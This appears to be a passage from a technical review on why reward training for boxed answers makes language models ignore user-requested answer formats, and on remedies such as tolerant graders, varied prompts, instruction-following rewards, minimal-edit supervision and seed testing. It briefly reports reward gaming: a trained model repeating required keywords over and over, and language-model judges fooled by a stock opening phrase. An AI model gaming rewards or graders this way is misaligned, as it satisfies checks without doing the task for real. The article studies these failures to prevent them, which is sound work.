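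Mehta and colleagues picked their examples from tasks that the model solved only after training, so we can't tell from this case how often it follows such instructions. Still, the agent had been told exactly which names to use and where to put them, which makes this failure the reverse of the one in the Pylint task. In Surge's training, the required names and formats changed from task to task, and the model could find them in the specification.

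## Which training choices keep a model responsive to stated conventions?

A team can keep a model responsive by changing the requested convention from task to task, as Surge did. It can also use a more tolerant grader, add rewards for following instructions, or correct violations with supervised examples. Each method has raised scores on at least one benchmark. But no published experiment appears to have trained a model to stop boxing its answers against the user's request, so the evidence for all four methods is indirect.

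### Graders that accept equivalent answers

Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers written in unfamiliar notation (false negatives). A language model acting as judge can recognize more notations, but it is easier to fool into accepting wrong answers (false positives). Cai and colleagues cite a study in which such judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

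They also trained four small models with different graders. The rule-based checker tested only whether the boxed answer equalled the key. In the runs with appeals, a small language model rechecked answers the rules had rejected. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Before | Rules | Judge | Rules and appeals | Appeals and corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
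| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Accepting more answers didn't reliably help. Training with the judge alone worked less well than training with the rules for every model, and it left Llama less accurate than before training. Adding an appeals step to the rules lowered accuracy in three of the four models, perhaps because the second judge accepted some wrong answers.

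The best results came from using the appeals to estimate the checker's false negative rate, ρ, and adjusting the update for it. An accepted output gets a weight of ρ and a rejected one gets ρ − 1. If ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the weight on a rejected output changes from −0.8 to −0.55, so a rejection counts for less when the checker rejects correct outputs more often.

This correction doesn't remove the pressure toward one format. In a further test, Cai and colleagues made the grader's errors depend on format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format but 45% of those in a riskier one, such as a decimal or an answer without a box. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without the correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, and training with it raised the average to 31.9%. But the weights for accepted and rejected answers differ by 1 whatever ρ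 is, so a correct answer in the standard format still gets an average weight 0.40 higher than a correct answer in a risky one. Cai and colleagues didn't measure which format the model used.

How well a model follows format requests depends partly on what the grader accepts during training. A grader can accept `#### 12.0` when the key is 12 and still require the answer in the requested place. If it accepts the answer anywhere, the model earns no extra reward for following the request. In the exploratory study of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct described earlier, use of the requested tags fell sharply under such a reward.

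In the crossed evaluation of SmolLM2, the interaction nearly disappeared when Chang and colleagues stopped rewarding the marker, but that would also happen if both trained models ignored requests. They caution that the result doesn't show that rewarding only the answer restores adherence to the other request.

### Prompts that vary the convention

A team can instead arrange the training so that only following the request earns the full reward. One version, based on GRPO, would work like this:

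1. Pick a question, and pick a convention at random from a list.
2. State the convention in the prompt, using one of several wordings.
3. Sample eight outputs from that prompt.
4. Read the answer only from the requested place, accept any equivalent notation, and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
5. Calculate the advantages within the group, update the model, and repeat.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems, half the prompts ask for a boxed answer and half for `####`, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 only if it uses the requested marker. Always boxing the answer then earns 0.35 on average, while following the request earns 0.7, because no single marker is accepted on every prompt.

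The model must already follow each convention on the list at least occasionally, or the reward will have nothing to reinforce. The problems should vary, since the models trained on whole-number answers after `####` learned to write only digits there. It would also make sense to include prompts that request no format and to read those answers leniently, so that the model doesn't learn that every question needs a marker.

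Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, tested a related method on three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each of 8,523 mathematics problems, they picked a prompt template at random from a set of 13, or 35 for one of the models. Some templates called for reasoning between tags, some for a separate check of the work, and some for ordinary free-form reasoning. For templates that required tags, they added a template-specific format reward to the accuracy reward. All outputs in a group came from the same template, so an output never gained an advantage just because its template was easier.

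Runs with varied templates had average accuracy 1.1, 3.8 and 2.3 points higher than DAPO, the most similar single-template method in the comparison. The smallest difference is weak evidence, because Lu and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. The single-template runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while runs with varied templates kept improving past 2,000. The templates require few resources, but benefiting from the added stability requires training for more steps. The runs took between 1.5 and 4 days on eight GPUs.

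Lu and colleagues read the outputs of a run that used the same varied templates but rewarded only accuracy, not format. They found that the model largely ignored the templates' instructions and reasoned in free form. Varying the instructions therefore isn't enough if the reward doesn't depend on following them.

However, the training varied only the layout of the reasoning. Under every template, the accuracy reward was based on the answer in a box, the marker that spread in the crossed evaluation. Lu and colleagues also report accuracy under different templates, but not how often outputs followed them. Their results suggest that one model can learn several layouts at once, but not that it would write `####` when asked.

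### Rewards for following instructions

Another approach is to train on mathematics and on ordinary instructions with constraints in the same run. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Trade-off* without using a stronger model to judge the responses. They added up to five constraints to each of about 3,000 instructions and mixed in 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, for which they rewarded correct answers.

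A program can check some constraints, such as valid JSON. For constraints that need judgment, such as imitating an author's style, Ren and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's own responses. For example, if the model is given the same story prompt with and without an instruction to write like Hemingway, the classifier learns to treat the response written with the instruction as satisfying the style constraint and the other as violating it. A response's reward is its average score across all the constraints in its prompt.

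The IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. The model's average on six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0%, although its scores on two sets of competition problems fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. The classifier scored a group of responses in 0.3 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter judge, but it agreed less well with human rankings.

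A higher IFEval score could come from practice on familiar kinds of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test this, with 300 prompts and 58 constraint types absent from IFEval's 25, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In 2025, leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the older list, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure overfitting alone.

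Their training experiments are better evidence. They used GRPO with IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 measures general response quality. For the last row, training also used a reward from a model of human preferences.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
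| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on a fixed list of constraints carried over to new ones but lowered the quality of responses. In one extreme case, the model had to find the most profitable price for a pot of flowers and include certain keywords in its answer. It repeated the keywords over and over. The preference reward restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

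The range of values used for each constraint in training also affected scores. When the training limits didn't overlap with the test limits (for example, a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test), scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched. A wider range that included the test values did as well as the matching range, and often better. This supports varying the details of a convention in training, as well as its name.

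Pyatkin and colleagues also left out whole categories of constraint from training. Leaving out detectable formats, the category closest to output conventions, barely changed the IFEval score, but the model already satisfied 94.2% of these constraints before training. It had little left to learn, so the result is weak evidence that format-following carries over easily from other instructions.

Another comparison suggests that relying on familiar tests can be misleading. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts for GRPO and for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 versus 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 versus 29.3).

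*VerIF* (2025) also reports some transfer. Training on constraints about length, keywords, format, content and style improved most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that the training didn't cover. The training combined program checks with a language-model judge. The resulting model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% when trained without the program checks and 74.7% when trained without the judge.

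None of these studies began with a known rewarded habit and measured how often the model reverted to it. IFEval and IFBench average over many constraints, so a model could improve on both while still boxing its answer when a user asked for `####`.

### Correcting only the first mistake

Supervised training can teach a model a response it never produces by itself. But a model trained on full worked examples also learns everything else they contain, including a fixed answer marker, as in Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

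Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, correct much less text. They sample a response, and an editor, either a script or a language model, finds the first place where it violates the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the response complies or reaches the limit of ten rounds. The supervised loss applies only to the replacements, which average fewer than two tokens each. A KL penalty on the text between them keeps the model close to its original behavior.

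The experiments used Qwen3-32B and six kinds of instruction about how to reason, such as using only capital letters, writing in JSON or avoiding commas. One version of the method used a fixed set of edits, and the other kept producing new edits for the model's latest mistakes. The comparison included GRPO with a reward for compliance, imitating complete GPT-5 responses, and imitating the full edited responses.

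| Training | Trained instructions | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitation, full edited responses | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitation, GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Fixed edits | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| New edits | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The models trained on fixed edits and on full edited responses had the same training text, so the gap between 87% and 40% comes mainly from how the training used it. The KL penalty probably contributed too. Without it, the model trained on fixed edits still reached 85% on the trained instructions, but its score on new kinds of instruction fell from 68% to 30%.

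GRPO's weakest result shows why supervision can be necessary. The model never complied with the JSON instruction before training, so GRPO had no compliant outputs to reinforce, and compliance stayed at zero. The two kinds of edit training raised it to 75% and 95%.

The version with new edits did best on the trained instructions, but on new instructions it did only half as well as the version with fixed edits. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on the remaining mistakes within the six trained categories. A team that keeps patching the conventions users complain about could have the same problem.

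The researchers also taught the model to draft a response, review it against the user's constraints and revise it. On IFEval prompts with one constraint, this training raised accuracy from 85% to 96% for the three constraint types it covered, but accuracy on the other types fell from 93% to 91%. When a draft broke a constraint, the model usually missed the violation during review, and it flagged and revised only 18% of these drafts.

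Yakovleva and colleagues' method should suit a model that habitually boxes its answers. If the model ends with "so there are `\boxed{18}` rolls" after a request for `####`, a script could replace the end-of-text marker with `####` and let the model continue. The edits would need to cover requests for both markers, since a correction can go too far. In one of the paper's examples, a model that began to reason in Chinese, as instructed, also wrote its answer in Chinese, and the editor had to change the answer back to English. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a convention that reinforcement learning had rewarded. The original runs took about ten hours on two computing nodes, and some of the edits required GPT-5, although a script would be enough for answer markers.

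### A test before release

A team can check for the problem whichever method it uses. It should start with at least two conventions that the starting model already follows, including the rewarded one. Chang and colleagues, for example, screened JSON and XML on 256 questions each before training and found about 98% adherence to both. The team then trains several models that differ only in their random seed. It gives the starting model and every trained model the same questions, requesting each convention in two or three wordings. Some questions should have answers of a kind rare in training, such as fractions.

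Testing more seeds makes rare failures easier to catch. If a recipe damages adherence in four runs out of five, as box training did, three seeds will almost certainly reveal it. If it does so in only one run out of five, three seeds will all look fine about half the time, and five seeds about a third of the time. The team should therefore always test the exact model it plans to release, and use the other seeds to judge whether the recipe is safe to use again.

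One program should check which markers each response contains, without looking at whether the answer is right. An extractor then tries to read the answer from the requested place. The share of outputs in which it finds a value is its reading rate, and strict accuracy is the product of two numbers:

strict accuracy = reading rate × accuracy among the answers read

Without the reading rate, a change in what the extractor can find looks like a change in ability, as in many of Lyu's comparisons. The extractor also shouldn't be the program that supplied the training reward. Chang and colleagues scored the same responses to box requests with both programs and found a gain of 3.9 points with the training program but 0.6 with their evaluation reader.

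The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a model tested on 1,000 questions before and after training with a reward for boxed answers. The first column of results is for prompts that ask for a box, and the others are for prompts that ask for `####`. Lenient accuracy counts a correct answer anywhere in the response.

| Model | Strict accuracy, box requested | Uses `####` | Contains a box | Reading rate | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
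|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 95% | 7% | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Seed 1 | 86% | 96% | 9% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| Seed 2 | 86% | 40% | 93% | 40% | 34% | 86% |
| Seed 3 | 85% | 99% | 70% | 99% | 59% | 85% |

With prompts that ask for a box, the three trained models look equally good. Only the `####` requests separate them.

Seed 1 gave the result the team wants. Its adherence differed by one point from before training, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Strict accuracy rose by 10 points, but about 4 of those came from the extractor parsing more responses. Before training, it couldn't parse 5% of responses even though they contained `####`, perhaps because of a currency sign.

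Seed 2 has learned to box its answers even when asked for a different format. It still solves the problems, as its lenient accuracy shows, but software that reads the number after `####` would find no answer in 60% of its responses.

Seed 3 has the highest adherence and would pass a test that only checks for the marker. But only about 60% of the values it writes after `####` are correct (59 divided by 99), while 85% of its responses contain the correct answer somewhere. It often writes the right answer in a box and a wrong one in the requested place.

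The average adherence of 78% across the three seeds isn't representative of any of them, so the team should report each seed separately. The table also can't show that rewarding boxes caused the failures. To test that, the team would need matching runs that reward another marker, or that reward correct answers in any form.
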